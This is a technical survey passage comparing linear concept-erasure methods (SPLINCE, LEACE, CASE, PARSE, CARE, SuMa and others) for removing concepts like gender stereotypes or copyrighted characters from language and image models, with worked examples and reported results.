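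The stretching follows from the two constraints. The vectors v and (0, 0.6, 0) differ only by a multiple of u. Since P deletes u, it must send both to the same vector, and the range constraint requires that vector to be v. P therefore stretches a vector of length 0.6 to length 1, a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67. If the angle between u and v is θ, orthogonally projecting u out of v leaves a vector of length sin θ, so the factor is 1/sin θ, which grows quickly as v gets closer to u.

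| Angle between target and neighbour | Neighbour's length after orthogonal projection | Largest stretch with SPLINCE | Average squared change, relative to LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 87% | 1.15 | 1.33 |
| 37° | 60% | 1.67 | 2.78 |
| 20° | 34% | 2.92 | 8.55 |
| 10° | 17% | 5.76 | 33.2 |

Anything else with a component along the stretched direction changes too, including random variation and errors in the estimates of s and f. Vectors that only resemble the target are also affected. An untypical horse at (0.95, 0.31, 0) becomes (0.41, 0.31, 0), a scaled-down copy of the neighbour, instead of vanishing.

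When the coordinates are correlated, how much SPLINCE changes the data depends on the angle between the concept and the kept feature after whitening. If the first two coordinates have a covariance of 0.5, SPLINCE changes the data by 1.44 on average, and if the covariance is −0.5, by 4.11. LEACE changes them by 0.75 in both cases. Keeping more features can increase the change SPLINCE makes but never reduce it, because the relevant angle is then between the concept and the span of those features.

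### Keeping a vector or keeping its readout

SPLINCE leaves the neighbour's vector unchanged. However, a later layer takes the dot product of its weights with the whole vector it receives, not with a single concept's vector. One could require the edit to preserve this dot product, called the readout, for every input.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, give a formula that does this. They want to know which concepts an image classifier needs for a prediction, so they erase concepts from the image's vector and check whether the prediction changes. Their method, Ortho, looks for a vector that is perpendicular to every erased concept, has the same dot product as before with every other concept on a list, and stays as close as possible to the original. The solution is

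r = x − C G⁺ (Cᵀx − t).

The columns of C are the concept vectors, G = CᵀC contains their pairwise dot products, and G⁺ is the pseudoinverse of G. The list t holds the dot product that the edited vector should have with each concept vector, which is 0 for an erased concept and the original value for a kept one. Canizales and colleagues get the concept vectors by passing captions through the text encoder of CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, so the method needs no labelled images.

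With u erased and v kept, Ortho is the map

(x₁, x₂, x₃) → (0, 1.33x₁ + x₂, x₃),

whose matrix is the transpose of SPLINCE's. The next table shows how differently the two behave. The readout is the dot product with the original v.

| Vector | Readout before | After SPLINCE | Readout | After Ortho | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u, target | 0.8 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0, 1.33, 0) | 0.8 |
| v, neighbour | 1 | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 1 | (0, 1.67, 0) | 1 |
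| (0, 1, 0) | 0.6 | (1.33, 1, 0) | 1.67 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.6 |
| w, unrelated | 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

Ortho preserves every readout of v, but it moves the target to where the original detector for u no longer detects it, rather than deleting u. If the concept's label covaried with the first coordinate, it now covaries with the second, and a newly trained linear classifier could use a score with 80% of the original correlation. Ortho therefore does not provide linear guardedness. This matters less to Canizales and colleagues, who study a classifier with fixed weights, than to someone who expects an attacker to train a new classifier.

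Ortho also preserves less than readers may infer from the table. Canizales and colleagues define the strength of a concept in an image as the cosine between their vectors, but the formula preserves dot products. The vector v grows to length 1.67, so its cosine with the original v falls from 1 to 0.6.

No linear map can delete the target and preserve all of the neighbour's readouts unless the two are perpendicular. The target u had a readout of 0.8 on the neighbour v, and a map that sends u to zero also sends that readout to zero. An engineer has to decide whether the neighbour's detector should keep responding to the target. If the target is horse and the neighbour is donkey, the donkey detector responds to a horse partly because of the animal content they share, and full erasure has to remove that response.

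SPLINCE has a different side effect in a network with fixed weights. After the edit, v still has a dot product of 0.8 with u, but the dot product of (0, 1, 0) with u rises from 0 to 1.33. A later layer that detects the target with its old weights will therefore respond to vectors that do not contain the target. Linear guardedness does not rule this out, because it concerns whether scores covary with the concept's label.

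### When the reference makes no difference

In the example, the score from the neighbour's detector (the readout on v) is 0.6x₂ after LEACE and 1.67x₂ after SPLINCE. Both are multiples of x₂, so they contain the same information at different scales. A classifier trained after the edit can adjust for the difference in scale.

Holstege and colleagues state this as Theorem 2. If two projections have the same kernel but different ranges, new classifiers trained on their edited vectors make exactly the same predictions for every input, provided the loss function has a unique minimum and no penalty on the size of the weights. The theorem covers any model that depends on the vector only through weighted sums, such as linear or logistic regression.

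This is because either set of edited vectors can be computed from the other. The projections P_A and P_B have the same kernel, so P_B deletes the difference between x and P_A x, which gives P_B P_A x = P_B x. Any weighted sum of the entries of P_B x is therefore also a weighted sum of the entries of P_A x, and vice versa. The same scores are available to both classifiers, so training selects the same one for each.

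The kernel alone therefore determines how much linear information about the neighbour is lost. In the example, the best score for the neighbour's label keeps 60% of its original correlation with that label after either edit. SPLINCE restores v to its full length, but it cannot recover the other 40%. This also explains why SPLINCE did no better than LEACE on He and colleagues' chest X-ray data after they retrained the linear classifiers.

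Holstege and colleagues say a reference feature is worth naming in two situations. One is when a network's later weights stay fixed. Those weights were trained on the feature at its original scale, which SPLINCE preserves on average. Language models are usually in this situation, because retraining even their last layer takes a lot of computation and data.

The other situation is retraining with regularisation, which penalises large weights to prevent overfitting. The stretching helps here because it lets a classifier use the kept feature with a smaller penalty. To produce the score x₂ from the edited vectors of the example, the classifier needs a weight vector of length 1 after LEACE but only 0.6 after SPLINCE, so a penalty on the squared length falls from 1 to 0.36.

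### Experiments with controlled correlation

Holstege and colleagues tested retraining with regularisation on two text datasets. The first, Bias in Bios, contains biographies labelled with a profession and a gender. They removed gender and kept whether the person is a professor. The second contains user comments in English, German and French, which they wanted to classify as toxic or not after removing language. This also tests the method on a concept with more than two values.

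The experiments used smaller training sets, drawn to vary how strongly the two labels were correlated. The biography sets differed in how often men were professors and women were not, and the comment sets differed in how often English comments were toxic. The test sets had no such correlation, so a classifier that had learned to use gender as a shortcut for profession would do badly on them. One measure was worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy for any combination of the two labels, such as female professors.

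They fine-tuned BERT for the biographies and a multilingual embedding model, ME5, for the comments. They then applied LEACE, SAL or SPLINCE to the last layer's vectors and fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights, choosing the penalty's strength on separate validation data. They repeated the procedure with different random seeds, three times for the biographies and five times for the comments.

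They expected the advantage of SPLINCE to grow with the correlation, because correlated labels usually have covariances that point in similar directions. Suppose a network encodes gender along one axis and profession along a perpendicular one, and the two labels, scaled to variance 1, have a correlation of 0.5. Then the covariances are s = (1, 0.5) and f = (0.5, 1), and the cosine between them is 0.8. They are as close as u and v in the example, even though the network encodes the two features along perpendicular axes. Whitening can reverse only some of this.

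Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE outperformed the other methods on Bias in Bios, and they conclude that it improves fairness in highly imbalanced data. Theorem 2 implies that the whole difference in this experiment comes from the penalty on the weights. They confirmed in a separate test without the penalty that the choice of range did not affect the predictions. An engineer who is free to retrain the classifier could therefore look for a better penalty instead of a better projection.

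The comparison is also narrow. Holstege and colleagues chose LEACE and SAL because they delete the same subspace as SPLINCE, which isolates the effect of the range. But this leaves out methods that give up linear guardedness to preserve more of the task, including the joint estimation method that Holstege and Wouters published a year earlier.

### Experiments with fixed language models

The tests on Llama, Meta's family of language models, are closer to the situation in which one would want a reference. Holstege and colleagues edited the vectors but not the weights that turn them into words. In these tests, SPLINCE should remove the stereotype attached to a profession and keep factual gender, as in the word "waitress". Holstege and colleagues report that it removed stereotypes while keeping the factual information that correlates with them.

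Keeping the covariance with factual gender does not guarantee that the model relies on factual gender exactly as much as before, because the two signals are correlated. Let the labels have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and let c_z and c_y be the covariances of the model's score with stereotype and factual gender. A regression on both signals at once gives factual gender the coefficient

(c_y − ρc_z) / (1 − ρ²).

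The subtracted term removes the part of c_y that belongs to the stereotype. SPLINCE sets c_z to zero and leaves c_y unchanged, so the coefficient on factual gender becomes c_y/(1 − ρ²), which is higher than before if ρ and c_z are positive. The stereotype's coefficient becomes −ρc_y/(1 − ρ²), which is negative if c_y is also positive. The edited model would then rely on factual gender more than the original did and give the stereotype negative weight. This calculation assumes that the edit and the regression are fitted on the same data.

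The same calculation shows a weakness in using a covariance as the reference. He and colleagues showed that s can contain a term from the neighbour, and by the same reasoning f can contain a term from the concept. When f does, SPLINCE protects part of the direction it is meant to remove, and the angle between s and f shrinks, which increases the stretching.

Holstege and colleagues also report that SPLINCE outperformed the baselines on Winobias, which tests whether a model can tell which of two people, each described by an occupation, a pronoun refers to. Some of the test sentences match gender stereotypes and others go against them. A model that has lost the stereotype but can still tell whom pronouns refer to should handle both kinds equally well.

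### Limits in practice

SPLINCE needs every vector in its fitting data to be labelled for both the concept and the kept feature. These labels are easy to get for professions in a labelled dataset, but harder for the many characters or animals that resemble a target in an image generator. SPLINCE's guarantee against recovering the concept is also no stronger than LEACE's, since it covers only linear classifiers.

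The effect of an edit also depends on the layer where it is made. Most of the experiments edit the last layer, where only one linear step remains before the output. Theorem 1 does not determine how an edit at an earlier layer changes the output, because it concerns covariances at the edited layer and later layers transform the vectors nonlinearly. Those layers may also work poorly on vectors that the edit has stretched beyond their usual length.

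The paper's evidence comes from text, apart from a visual demonstration on black-and-white images. Holstege and colleagues also do not consider edits to a network's weights. Methods for image generators often make such edits in the cross-attention layers, which lie well before the output, so results for the last layer of a language model are weak evidence of how SPLINCE would perform there.

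## The view that only the part outside the reference should be removed

LEACE and SPLINCE delete every direction of the target concept, including those it shares with neighbouring concepts. Other researchers think this removes too much. A picture of Bruce Lee contains features that only he has, but also the general look of a human face, which pictures of Tom Cruise contain too. If the shared features are not part of the target, an edit should keep them and remove only what lies outside the reference subspace.

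Kodge and colleagues argue from retraining that an edited network should behave like one that never saw the target. A network trained without cats still learns about fur and four legs from dogs, so removing "cat" should leave those features in place. When they removed "cat" from a ten-class image classifier, the edited network assigned many of the cat pictures to other animals, mostly dogs. A network retrained without cats showed a similar pattern.

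The argument is weaker for a target such as Van Gogh. Other painters share some of his brushwork, but the brushwork is much of what someone erasing his style wants to remove. Removing only the part outside the reference also gives up linear guardedness, because a classifier can usually predict the target from the part that remains.

What counts as shared depends on the reference. Suppose again that a network encodes horse as a + h, where a is generic animal content and h is specific to horses, and encodes n neighbours as a + d₁, a + d₂ and so on, all with perpendicular parts of length 1. The part of horse that lies in the span of the neighbours is

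n/(n + 1) · a + 1/(n + 1) · (d₁ + … + dₙ).

With donkey as the only neighbour, the "shared" part of the horse vector is half the donkey vector. With nine neighbours, it is 0.9a plus a tenth of each neighbour's own content, which is much closer to the generic animal vector a.

### Deep Unlearning and joint subspace estimation

Kodge and colleagues run a small sample of images through a classifier and apply singular value decomposition to the vectors at each layer. This gives one set of directions for the class to forget and another for the classes to retain. They write the projections onto these two sets as P_f and P_r, and compute P_f(I − P_r) to pick out the part of the forget space that the retained classes do not use. They then change the layer's weights to subtract this part from its inputs.

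The projections need weights of their own. A full decomposition returns directions that span the whole space, so P_r would be the identity, I − P_r would be zero, and the edit would do nothing. Kodge and colleagues therefore multiply each direction by

λ = αr / ((α − 1)r + 1),

where r is the direction's share of the total squared singular values. At α = 1 the weight equals r, and as α grows, every direction with nonzero r approaches a weight of 1. They choose α separately for the two spaces by trying many combinations. For the cat class the best values were 100 for the retained space and 3 for the forget space. A direction with 1% of the total then gets a weight of 0.50 for protection but only 0.03 for removal.

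They tested the method on ten of the 1,000 classes of photographs in ImageNet, one class at a time. A vision transformer's accuracy fell from 81% to 0.2% on the forgotten class and from 80.0% to 78.5% on the others. This took about 1,500 images. An earlier method, selective synaptic dampening, reduced accuracy on the other classes less, but only with ten times as many retained images.

In 2024, a year before SPLINCE, Holstege and colleagues proposed joint subspace estimation (JSE), a related method for correlated labels. JSE estimates two subspaces at once, such as one for the background of a bird photograph, which should be removed, and one for the type of bird, which should be kept. It trains a logistic regression for each label and requires the two weight vectors to be perpendicular. An inner loop projects out the direction for the type of bird and repeats the search until it finds no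 more such directions, so the remaining background direction is perpendicular to all of them. An outer loop then projects out this background direction and starts again.

A candidate direction has to pass two tests before JSE removes it. It must predict the background better than a constant guess does, and better than it predicts the type of bird. INLP uses only the first test. The second test protects the bird-type feature, but it also means JSE can stop while a linear classifier can still predict the background.

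JSE assumes that the two subspaces are perpendicular, or at least that perpendicular parts of them carry most of the information. In the running example, the target u = (1, 0, 0) and its neighbour v = (0.8, 0.6, 0) are not perpendicular. The experiments suggest that this assumption matters. On photographs of birds and faces, JSE preserved more accuracy than INLP and LEACE, especially when the labels were strongly correlated. On the sentence pairs of MultiNLI, it did only about as well as LEACE, and Holstege and colleagues suspect that the two concepts came to overlap during BERT's fine-tuning.

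### The closest edit that leaves the reference unchanged

CASE (cross-attention subspace erasure), the method of Moon and colleagues, allows the concept and reference subspaces to overlap. Let P_F and P_R be the orthogonal projections onto the concept and reference subspaces. Plain removal applies I − P_F. CASE applies the matrix E that is closest to I − P_F among all matrices that leave every vector in the reference subspace unchanged (E P_R = P_R). Distance here is the sum of squared differences between the matrices' entries.

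To solve this, split each input into a part inside the reference and a part perpendicular to it. The constraint requires E to leave the first part alone. It does not restrict what E does to the second part, so the closest choice is to treat that part exactly as plain removal would. Adding the two gives

E = P_R + (I − P_F)(I − P_R) = I − P_F(I − P_R).

CASE takes the part of a vector outside the reference, finds that part's component in the concept subspace, and subtracts this component from the original vector. In the example, the part of u outside v is (0.36, −0.48, 0), whose component along u is 0.36. CASE therefore subtracts 0.36u from u, leaving 0.64u. The neighbour v has no part outside the reference, so it does not change.

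CASE leaves a share of the target equal to cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the target and the reference. This share is 25% at 60 degrees and 97% at 10 degrees, so CASE removes almost nothing from a target very close to its reference.

In the example, CASE also loses no information. It maps (x₁, x₂, x₃) to (0.64x₁ + 0.48x₂, x₂, x₃), and x₁ can be calculated from that output. A newly trained linear classifier could therefore predict the target as well as before, and the edit would map an input of 1.56u to u. In general, E can be inverted unless some direction in the concept subspace is perpendicular to the whole reference. The edit works because later layers keep their old weights and receive a weaker signal. If a direction is nearly perpendicular to the reference, the signal may be too weak to matter.

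How well CASE separates what is specific to the target from what it shares with its neighbours also depends on the dimension of the concept subspace. With nine neighbours as the reference and a + h as the only concept direction, CASE turns horse into 0.45(a + h), which weakens the animal content and the horse-specific content equally. If the horse prompts vary enough for the concept subspace to contain a and h as separate directions, CASE turns horse into 0.9a, which keeps most of the animal content and removes everything specific to horses.

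CASE therefore records a wide range of activations. For a target such as Mickey Mouse, Moon and colleagues use six prompts for the character and six for each of nine other characters. They run each prompt from ten random starting images and record the output of all 16 cross-attention layers at ten denoising steps, averaged over the positions in the image. To compare these activations with text vectors, they built a concept subspace from each, using the same six target prompts, and trained a classifier on each subspace to recognise the target. On new, more varied prompts, the classifier using activations found about five times as many target prompts as the one using text vectors. The test did not measure how often each classifier mistook other prompts for the target.

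The activations are weighted sums of values, so the guarantee for the reference applies to the values. Moon and colleagues also multiply the same matrix E into the key weights. But a different weight matrix produces the keys, and the derivation does not ensure that a direction has the same meaning there. So the edit can still change a neighbour's picture by changing where in the image each word has influence.

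### CURE and its weighted projections

A year earlier, *CURE* (Das Biswas, Roy and Roy, 2025) applied the same combination of projections to text vectors, before the cross-attention layers convert them into keys and values. CURE multiplies the weight matrices W_K and W_V by I − P_f(I − P_r). It takes about two seconds and changes 2.23% of the model's weights.

CURE uses the weighting formula from Deep Unlearning, but with the same α for both projections. Das Biswas and colleagues set α to 2 for most targets and to 5 for nudity, where they wanted stronger erasure. At α = 2, a direction with half of the total gets a weight of 0.67 and one with a tenth gets 0.18. At α = 5, these weights rise to 0.83 and 0.36. If a concept or reference has only one direction, that direction always gets a weight of 1, so CURE and CASE use the same matrix in the three-dimensional example.

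With more directions, the weights make the protection incomplete. If a reference direction has weight λ, CURE still subtracts a fraction 1 − λ of what removal without a reference would subtract from it, or about a third when λ is 0.67. CASE fully protects the directions it keeps by giving them a weight of 1, but it doesn't protect the ones it drops.

Das Biswas and colleagues erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion 1.4, one at a time. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 1.3% of pictures, down from 78.2%, and the other nine in 79.6%, up from 78.2%. But they used no retained concepts in this experiment or in the one on nudity, so P_r was zero and CURE was just weighted removal. The results show that weighted removal can spare other objects when they differ as much as a church and a golf ball, but they do not test the effect of using a reference.

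The reference mattered more when Das Biswas and colleagues erased up to 1,000 artists while preserving other styles. Pictures in the preserved styles began to change visibly after about 50 erasures, although their CLIP scores stayed stable. In Moon and colleagues' later tests, CURE left styles, characters and celebrities recognisable in more than 40% of pictures, compared with 8 to 21% for CASE.

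### Making the concept perpendicular to the reference first

The other way to protect the reference is to change the concept subspace before deleting it. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) does this with PARSE, a method that edits the values in cross-attention. PARSE subtracts from each concept vector its component in the reference, orthonormalizes the results, and projects them out. If the columns of N are the new basis vectors, the edit is P = I − NNᵀ. Every column of N is orthogonal to the reference, so P leaves the reference unchanged.

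The hard form of Upman and colleagues' method CARE (covariance-aware retained-subspace erasure) performs the same operation for a single target vector. They also keep AdaVD's gate, which weakens the edit for values that do not resemble the target.

In the example, the part of u outside v has length 0.6 and points along m = (0.6, −0.8, 0). Deleting m turns u into (0.64, 0.48, 0), which is 0.8v, so the edited target points in the same direction as the reference. In general, this edit replaces a target vector with its orthogonal projection onto the reference. CASE also projects that result back onto the concept subspace, which gives 0.64u. The next table compares the edits, all of which leave the unrelated vector w unchanged.

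| Vector | Plain removal | SPLINCE | CASE | PARSE and CARE's hard form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u, target | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0.64, 0, 0) | (0.64, 0.48, 0) |
| v, neighbour | (0, 0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | (0.8, 0.6, 0) |
| (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1.33, 1, 0) | (0.48, 1, 0) | (0.48, 0.36, 0) |
| Largest stretch of any vector | 1 | 1.67 | 1.15 | 1 |

PARSE uses an orthogonal projection, so it never lengthens a vector. It also preserves the neighbour's readout for every input, because P is symmetric and so v·Px equals v·x. SPLINCE and CASE do not preserve this readout. The drawbacks of PARSE are that a donkey detector still responds to a horse as strongly as before, and that (0, 1, 0) loses 40% of its length.

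PARSE destroys some information in this example, while CASE does not. If the coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1 and the label covaries only with the first, the best linear score after PARSE keeps 80% of its original correlation with the label. Both edits have the same effect on the score that a detector with its old weights for u gives to u, lowering the dot product from 1 to 0.64.

After each edit, PARSE also checks whether the target can still be produced. It learns a new word vector that brings the target back and converts this trigger into a value vector. It then removes the parts of the trigger that lie in the reference or that it has already deleted. If the remainder exceeds 0.6 of the trigger's length, PARSE adds it to the concept basis and repeats the edit, up to five times. A trigger that lies mostly inside the reference is never added, so the search cannot remove the shared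 part.

The reference must not be too large either. PARSE retains every word in the text encoder's vocabulary that it does not select for erasure, about 40,000 on average over five targets. Value vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have at most 1,280 entries, so those of 40,000 words could easily span the whole space. No part of the target would then lie outside the reference, and the edit would have no effect unless the reference basis left out some directions. The choice of which directions to leave out determines which neighbours the basis actually protects.

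Saha and colleagues tested the method with and without the step that makes the concept perpendicular to the reference. The table gives the FID of pictures made from ordinary captions and the recovery rate under CCE, an attack that learns a new word vector for the erased concept. The unedited model has an FID of 14.23.

| Target | Trigger search | Recovery without the step | Recovery with it | FID without the step | FID with it |
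|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | No | 22.0% | 24.0% | 15.15 | 14.70 |
| Nudity | Yes | 4.2% | 3.4% | 15.20 | 14.24 |
| Van Gogh | No | 20.0% | 10.0% | 14.55 | 14.28 |
| Van Gogh | Yes | 7.5% | 6.0% | 14.40 | 14.30 |
| Garbage truck | No | 26.0% | 13.0% | 14.70 | 14.38 |
| Garbage truck | Yes | 10.5% | 8.6% | 14.55 | 14.42 |

The step lowered FID every time, as expected from removing less. It also lowered the recovery rate in five of the six comparisons, which the algebra does not explain, since keeping part of the target should make it easier to recover. The recovery rate rose, as expected, only for nudity without the trigger search. The FID figures are weak evidence about close neighbours, because ordinary captions seldom mention them. However, Saha and colleagues show that the edited model still draws a tow truck after they erase garbage trucks.

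### What happens when CASE is repeated

Applying PARSE's edit a second time has no further effect, but applying CASE a second time reduces 0.64u to 0.41u, and after ten applications only about 1% of u remains. So although CASE consists of two projections, it is not itself a projection.

If the concept and reference subspaces share no direction, repeating CASE converges to the oblique projection that deletes the concept subspace and keeps both the reference subspace and everything perpendicular to the two. Every vector is the sum of a part in the concept subspace, a part in the reference subspace, and a part perpendicular to both. CASE leaves the second and third parts unchanged. It replaces the first part x with P_F P_R x, whose length is at most cos²θ times that of x, where θ is the smallest angle between the subspaces. Since θ is greater than zero, repeating CASE shrinks the first part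 to zero. SPLINCE uses the same oblique projection when the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.

In the example, the limit is (x₁, x₂, x₃) → (1.33x₂, x₂, x₃), as in the table. One application of CASE is thus a first step from doing nothing towards SPLINCE's full removal. Stopping there limits the stretching of any vector to about 15%, whatever the angle, while the oblique projection stretches some vectors by a factor of 1/sin θ.

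The number of applications needed depends on how close the concepts are. Leaving less than 10% of the target takes six applications when the angle between them is 37 degrees and 76 when it is 10 degrees. If the two subspaces share a direction, no number of applications removes it, because it lies in the reference.

Choosing a weight update directly also avoids the repetition. *HOSE* (2026) restricts all changes to a layer's weights to directions perpendicular to the preserved concepts, so inputs inside the reference produce the same output as before. The change to the target's output then depends only on the target's part outside the reference. In the example that part has length 0.6, so a large enough update can cancel u completely, and the result is again the oblique projection. But *HOSE* is designed to produce a chosen safe output instead of zero, so it also belongs with the methods that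 replace a concept.

### CARE's soft version

The version of CARE that Upman and colleagues recommend does not protect the reference exactly. It starts from the value vector t of the target and a few anchors, whose value vectors form the rows of a matrix B. With M anchors, the direction to remove is

d = (BᵀB/M + γI)⁻¹ t.

Upman and colleagues call BᵀB/M the retained covariance, although they do not subtract the average first. If the anchors' average squared component along one of this matrix's main directions is λ, CARE divides the target's component along that direction by λ + γ. It divides components along directions the anchors do not use by γ alone, so those directions have more weight in d. CARE then multiplies each value's component along d by AdaVD's gate and subtracts the result from the value.

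In the example, v is the only anchor and γ = 0.5. The target is u = 0.8v + 0.6m, where m is the direction perpendicular to v that PARSE deletes. Dividing the first coefficient by 1.5 and the second by 0.5 gives d = 0.53v + 1.2m, which points mostly along m. With the gate fully open, removing d moves v by 0.41, compared with 0.8 for plain removal, and leaves u with a component of 0.24 along its original direction.

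| γ | Distance v moves | Share of u left along u |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0, the hard form | 0 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Approaching infinity, AdaVD's direction | 0.80 | 0 |

The numbers for a given γ apply only to vectors of length 1. If the anchors' values were ten times as long, the covariance would be 100 times as large, and the same γ would protect them much more strongly.

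In the experiments, erasure changed less smoothly with γ than in the table. Upman and colleagues erased Bruce Lee using six anchors. His CLIP score was about 31 in the unedited model and still 30 at γ = 0.05 and 0.1, so the edit had hardly any effect. At γ = 0.2 the score fell to 17.2, below the 19.0 of AdaVD in the same test, and higher values of γ changed it little. The settings closest to the hard form thus gave the best protection but almost no erasure. PARSE erases successfully with a hard form, but it removes many directions and adds more when it finds a trigger.

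Upman and colleagues used γ = 0.5 for cartoon characters and 0.2 for art styles. They ran CARE on the prompts from the AdaVD paper and took the other methods' scores from that paper. After erasing Snoopy, CARE had a CLIP score of 19.42 for Snoopy and an FID of 4.43 for Mickey Mouse, compared with 20.28 and 5.72 for AdaVD. CARE also had a lower FID for SpongeBob, Pikachu, dogs and legislators. The gains were larger for some faces and styles. After erasing Bruce Lee, CARE had an FID of 5.9 for Tom Cruise, compared with 13.1 for AdaVD. After erasing Monet, it had a lower CLIP score for Monet (24.6, compared with 26.3) and a lower FID for all four other painters.

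In most of the experiments, CARE seems to erase the target more thoroughly than AdaVD does. This is better than expected from the algebra, since in the example CARE protects the neighbour by leaving more of the target than AdaVD does. The discrepancy may arise because the prompts' values only partly match the recorded vector t. Upman and colleagues also measured erasure with ordinary prompts, but any surviving part of the target would matter most under an attack.

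Their more detailed figures also cast doubt on the protection in the Snoopy test. When CARE erased Snoopy, SpongeBob's CLIP score fell from 27.3 to 22.7, while AdaVD left it at 27.3. Even MACE, which changed the SpongeBob pictures drastically according to FID, left a higher CLIP score of 23.3. CARE's FID of 7.4 suggests that its pictures stayed close to the originals, which is hard to reconcile with their matching the word "SpongeBob" so much less well. When CARE erased Snoopy and Mickey together, SpongeBob's score was 27.2.

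In that joint test, CARE erased Mickey less well than AdaVD, with a CLIP score of 22.55 compared with 19.93 for AdaVD and 26.57 for the unedited model. Mickey's score barely changed, to 22.56, when SpongeBob was added to the erased characters. CARE computes a separate direction for each target but uses the same anchors for all of them, so Mickey may overlap more with the anchors than Snoopy does. Snoopy was the only character Upman and colleagues erased on its own, so their results can't distinguish this explanation from an effect of joint removal. They describe the weaker erasure as the intended compromise, since the characters they kept changed less. A company that has to remove Mickey Mouse would probably prefer AdaVD's result.

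## The view that the concept should be mapped onto a nearby reference subspace

After an engineer erases "garbage truck" from an image generator, the model still produces an image when a user asks for a garbage truck. Methods such as ESD push that image away from what the original model would have produced, but don't specify what should replace it. Training can then change the image in many ways, some of which also affect unrelated content. Nguyen and colleagues argue that an edit should map the concept to a specific destination near it, because a shorter move needs a smaller change to the weights.

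This relation is exact for a single vector. Suppose a weight matrix W maps the text vector c to Wc, and the edited matrix should map it to t. The smallest change to W that does this has size ‖t − Wc‖/‖c‖, where the size of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The change shifts the output for every other vector in proportion to that vector's dot product with c. The table shows the effect on the target u = (1, 0, 0) and its neighbour v = (0.8, 0.6, 0) when W is the identity.

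| New output for u | Size of the change | Distance v moves |
|---|---|---|
| −u, the opposite side | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 0, deletion | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| v, the neighbour itself | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 0.8v, the nearest point on the line through v | 0.60 | 0.48 |

A nearby destination reduces the damage to the neighbour but does not prevent it, so mapping methods usually protect the neighbour separately as well.

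Nguyen and colleagues compared pushing and mapping within their method, SuMa (subspace mapping). In the pushing version, training moves the target's outputs at least a set distance from their old positions, in any direction. Compared with mapping, pushing raised FID (lower is better) on general captions from 18.6 to 22.0 for the English springer, a breed of dog, and from 17.2 to 20.3 for Van Gogh's style, but it made the targets slightly harder to recover, by two or three percentage points.

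The idea of mapping goes back to Concept Ablation, the 2023 method that Wang and colleagues call ConAbl. It retrains the generator so that the prompt "grumpy cat" leads to the noise prediction that the original model makes for "cat". Unified Concept Editing (UCE), from 2024, does something similar without training. It replaces W₀, the original key or value matrix of a cross-attention layer, with the matrix W that minimises

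Σ‖W cᵢ − W₀ cᵢ*‖² + Σ‖W cⱼ − W₀ cⱼ‖².

The first sum runs over the targets cᵢ, each with a substitute cᵢ*, and the second runs over the concepts to keep. This is a least-squares problem, so W has a closed-form solution. Mapping a target onto a substitute does not by itself guarantee much protection for close neighbours. In Wang and colleagues' Monet test, for example, ConAbl changed other painters' styles far more than AdaVD, which uses no substitute.

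### How SuMa builds its two subspaces

Concept Ablation and UCE act on particular prompts or vectors. To find out how far the effect of such an edit extends beyond its target, Nguyen and colleagues learned new word vectors for five concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and saved versions from late in training. When they erased one version with Concept Ablation, the others, whose cosine similarity to it was between 0.6 and 1, also stopped producing the concept. But a word vector newly learned in the edited model still produced it, and that vector's cosine similarity to the earlier ones was only 0.3 to 0.4.

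They inferred that erasing a vector also erases others whose cosine with it is above about 0.6, and that a concept extends beyond that range. When they repeated the erasing and relearning several times, the vectors found after the first three had an average cosine above 0.6 with the span of those three. This fits their finding that the concept usually came back after they erased two vectors together, but rarely after three.

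Nguyen and colleagues computed a single vector whose cosine with each of the three vectors was above 0.6. Erasing it erased all three, but the concept could still return through other vectors, so one vector could not replace the span.

SuMa therefore builds a target subspace and a reference subspace together:

1. It erases the concept from a copy of the model with Concept Ablation.
2. It learns a word vector that produces the concept in this copy. The vector from the end of the learning, u, goes into the target set, and the vector from an early stage, v, goes into the reference set.
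3. It erases u from the copy as well, and repeats the second step to find the next pair.
4. It places each saved vector in a short prompt, runs the prompt through the text encoder and multiplies the result by the key and value weights of every cross-attention layer. The outputs are the basis vectors of the two subspaces at that layer.

The early vectors work as a reference because they still represent something general, such as a cat instead of Grumpy Cat or a robot instead of R2D2. They are also closer to the final vectors than written words are. For R2D2, the early vector was 0.64 from the target vector, compared with 1.23 for the written word. For the English springer, the distances were 0.72 and 0.96.

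This method of finding a reference fails if learning doesn't pass through a general stage before it reaches the target concept. For nudity, the early vectors already showed the target, so SuMa had no reference to map it onto.

### The losses and the frozen weights

Let the columns of V be the reference vectors at one layer. The orthogonal projection onto their span is

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The inverse corrects for the columns' lengths and the angles between them. If v from the example is the only column, P maps u to 0.8v.

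Write e(u) for the text encoder's output for the prompt that contains u. W is the original weight matrix, which stays frozen, and W′ is a copy that starts out equal to W and that training changes. SuMa adds up two losses over all layers and all saved vectors:

- The mapping loss is ‖W′e(u) − P W e(u)‖². It is zero when the edited layer turns the target into the projection of its original output onto the reference.
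- The reference loss is ‖W′e(v) − P W e(v)‖². The original output W e(v) already lies in the reference, so P leaves it as it is. The loss therefore measures how far the edited layer has moved the reference vectors.

Nguyen and colleagues print the same symbol for W and W′ in both formulas and indicate only in a figure caption that one copy changes. The distinction is essential because if W′ appeared in both places and P stayed fixed, training could bring both losses to zero by setting all the weights to zero. P and the second product in each loss have to come from the frozen model.

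The third loss comes from Concept Ablation. It compares the edited model's noise prediction for the target with the frozen model's prediction for a general term, such as "cat" for Grumpy Cat. The printed formula swaps the two prompts, which would train the model to draw Grumpy Cat when asked for a cat, but the paper's description of Concept Ablation makes the intended order clear. Although this loss depends on the whole network's output, training changes only the key and value weights.

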